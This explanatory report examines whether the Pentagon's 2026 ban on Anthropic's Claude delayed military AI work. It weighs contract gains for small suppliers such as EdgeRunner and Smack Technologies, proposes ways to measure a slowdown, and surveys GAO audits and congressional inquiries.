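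People inside the department also kept using AI. One official told Vincent that staff had to run a finished product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. One manager's rule doesn't show how widely AI was used, but it would be surprising if the department were generally retreating from the technology.

The department could have lost several months of work on Maven in 2026 and still be better off in 2027 because it no longer depends on one company. Michael's argument is a good one against the idea that the ban did lasting damage, but it doesn't rule out short-term disruption, such as the official's staff going back to Excel.

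### Did smaller suppliers gain?

Some small companies said that the break with Anthropic sped up their own military work. Reuters interviewed several of them in April for *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026). Tyler Sweatt, the head of Second Front, described a "massive increase in demand". Second Front helps other companies meet the requirements of secure Pentagon networks. The two most detailed cases were EdgeRunner AI, which makes AI that runs offline on a device, and Smack Technologies, a 19-person company that makes planning software.

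#### EdgeRunner

EdgeRunner had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract and signed it within weeks of the ban. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, told Reuters, "I can't prove that the Anthropic drama sped this up," though he suspected it had.

His caution is justified, because a contract that has been in the queue for over a year may have just reached the front of it. EdgeRunner AI's announcement, *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*, says the Space Force wanted the product to modernize its purchasing process and does not describe it as a replacement for Claude. Saltsman also told Reuters that the military was moving faster partly because Pentagon leaders were pressing officials to cut through procurement bureaucracy. That pressure would have helped EdgeRunner with or without the ban.

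Saltsman told Reuters in April that the military had said EdgeRunner could get Impact Level 6 clearance, which covers secret data, within three months instead of the usual 18 or more. HSToday's *U.S. Navy Approves EdgeRunner AI for Sensitive Military Ops* reported that the Navy granted the clearance. EdgeRunner announced the approval on June 1, less than two months after the interview.

The approval was fast, but the cause is uncertain. In the company's announcement, Saltsman credited the "urgency and execution" of the Navy's information warfare center and his own engineers. He did not mention Anthropic, but this is weak evidence either way, because a press release that thanks a customer would be unlikely to mention the customer's dispute with another supplier.

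#### Smack Technologies

Smack won a Marine Corps contract in March 2025 and delivered a prototype in October. The software cuts a planning process from months to about 15 minutes. The project then stalled because the Marine Corps had budgeted full production for fiscal year 2027. Within weeks of the ban, officials were asking how soon production could start in 2026. Reuters called this an acceleration of more than a year.

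That figure appears to rest on a mistake. Reuters wrote that fiscal year 2027 meant October 2027 at the earliest, but the federal government's fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, 2026. If Reuters had the right fiscal year, production in the last three months of 2026 would have been on the original schedule, and a summer start would have been a few months early. If it had the wrong fiscal year but the right date, the larger gain could be real. Either way, the April report describes meetings and "very specific guidance" but no delivery.

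The companies also had a reason to emphasize the trend, since investors had started calling them. Reuters spoke to firms that were doing well and did not count those whose contracts were still pending. A better test would compare how long all small AI suppliers waited for contracts before and after February 27, and check whether the wait fell more for products that could replace Claude than for other products.

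If the break caused these gains, they came from the February ban, because Reuters published its report three months before the July order. The gains would also only partly offset a slowdown elsewhere, since a faster contract for Marine Corps planners does not help an intelligence analyst who has lost a search tool.

### How to measure a slowdown

The most direct way to measure a delay would be to compare, for each program that used Claude, the delivery date planned before February 27 with the date the military received a working product. Smack's is the only program in these accounts with dates from before and after the break. Reuters did not report that it ever depended on Claude, and its dates are in doubt.

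Measuring staff time would reveal smaller losses, which might not delay any delivery. For example, if 1,000 analysts each lost half an hour a day for 60 working days while learning a new model, the total would be 30,000 hours, or about 15 people working for a year. The Pentagon has not published a figure for staff time lost this way.

How well the replacement models perform also matters, because a quick switch to a worse tool is still a setback. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* on October 26 that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude, which fairly describes the public evidence. They also wrote that the military was still struggling to remove the model, but they supported this with links to two news reports from March, which can't show whether it was still true in October.

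Even complete records of programs that used Claude would not show how much the ban delayed them, because military AI projects run late for many other reasons. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identified eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as an example. An auditor would need to compare the programs that used Claude with similar programs that never did. If programs with Claude were delayed by four months on average and those without it by three, the ban would account for roughly one month.

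The same method could separate the effects of the July order from those of the wider ban. Air Force contractors had to finish removing Anthropic software by September 1, while Army and Navy contractors doing similar work generally faced the department's September 29 deadline. If the Air Force contractors lost more time than the others between July 9 and the August notice, the earlier deadline would be a likely reason.

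Hegseth's January strategy required the department's AI systems to allow "component replacement at commercial velocity", as quoted in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026). Removing Claude took about seven months, which was slow by that standard, partly because the department had built systems around one model before the dispute.

### Audits and congressional inquiries

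Auditors have not measured a delay from the ban. In October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI. The office had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). That shortage predates any effect of the ban and concerns oversight rather than delivery.

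In another audit, GAO found that the agencies it reviewed, including the Defense Department, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. This helps explain why the data are missing, since a department that doesn't collect those lessons is unlikely to have a good record of what it lost by removing Claude.

Members of Congress have mostly asked about issues other than whether military AI was slowed. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced an investigation into the designation and OpenAI's new contract, with answers due by April 6. She was concerned about civilian harm and Americans' privacy. In September, Democratic lawmakers worried that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it effectively, possibly leading to faulty operations, according to Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. If they are right, the military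 was adopting AI too fast in at least some areas.

Two later efforts could produce more relevant information. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) reported that in late October the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing that would cover AI vendor contracts. A bipartisan Senate bill would make the defense secretary create new reporting requirements for the commercial AI models the military uses, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Such reports would help settle the question only if they included delivery dates and the dates each program changed models.
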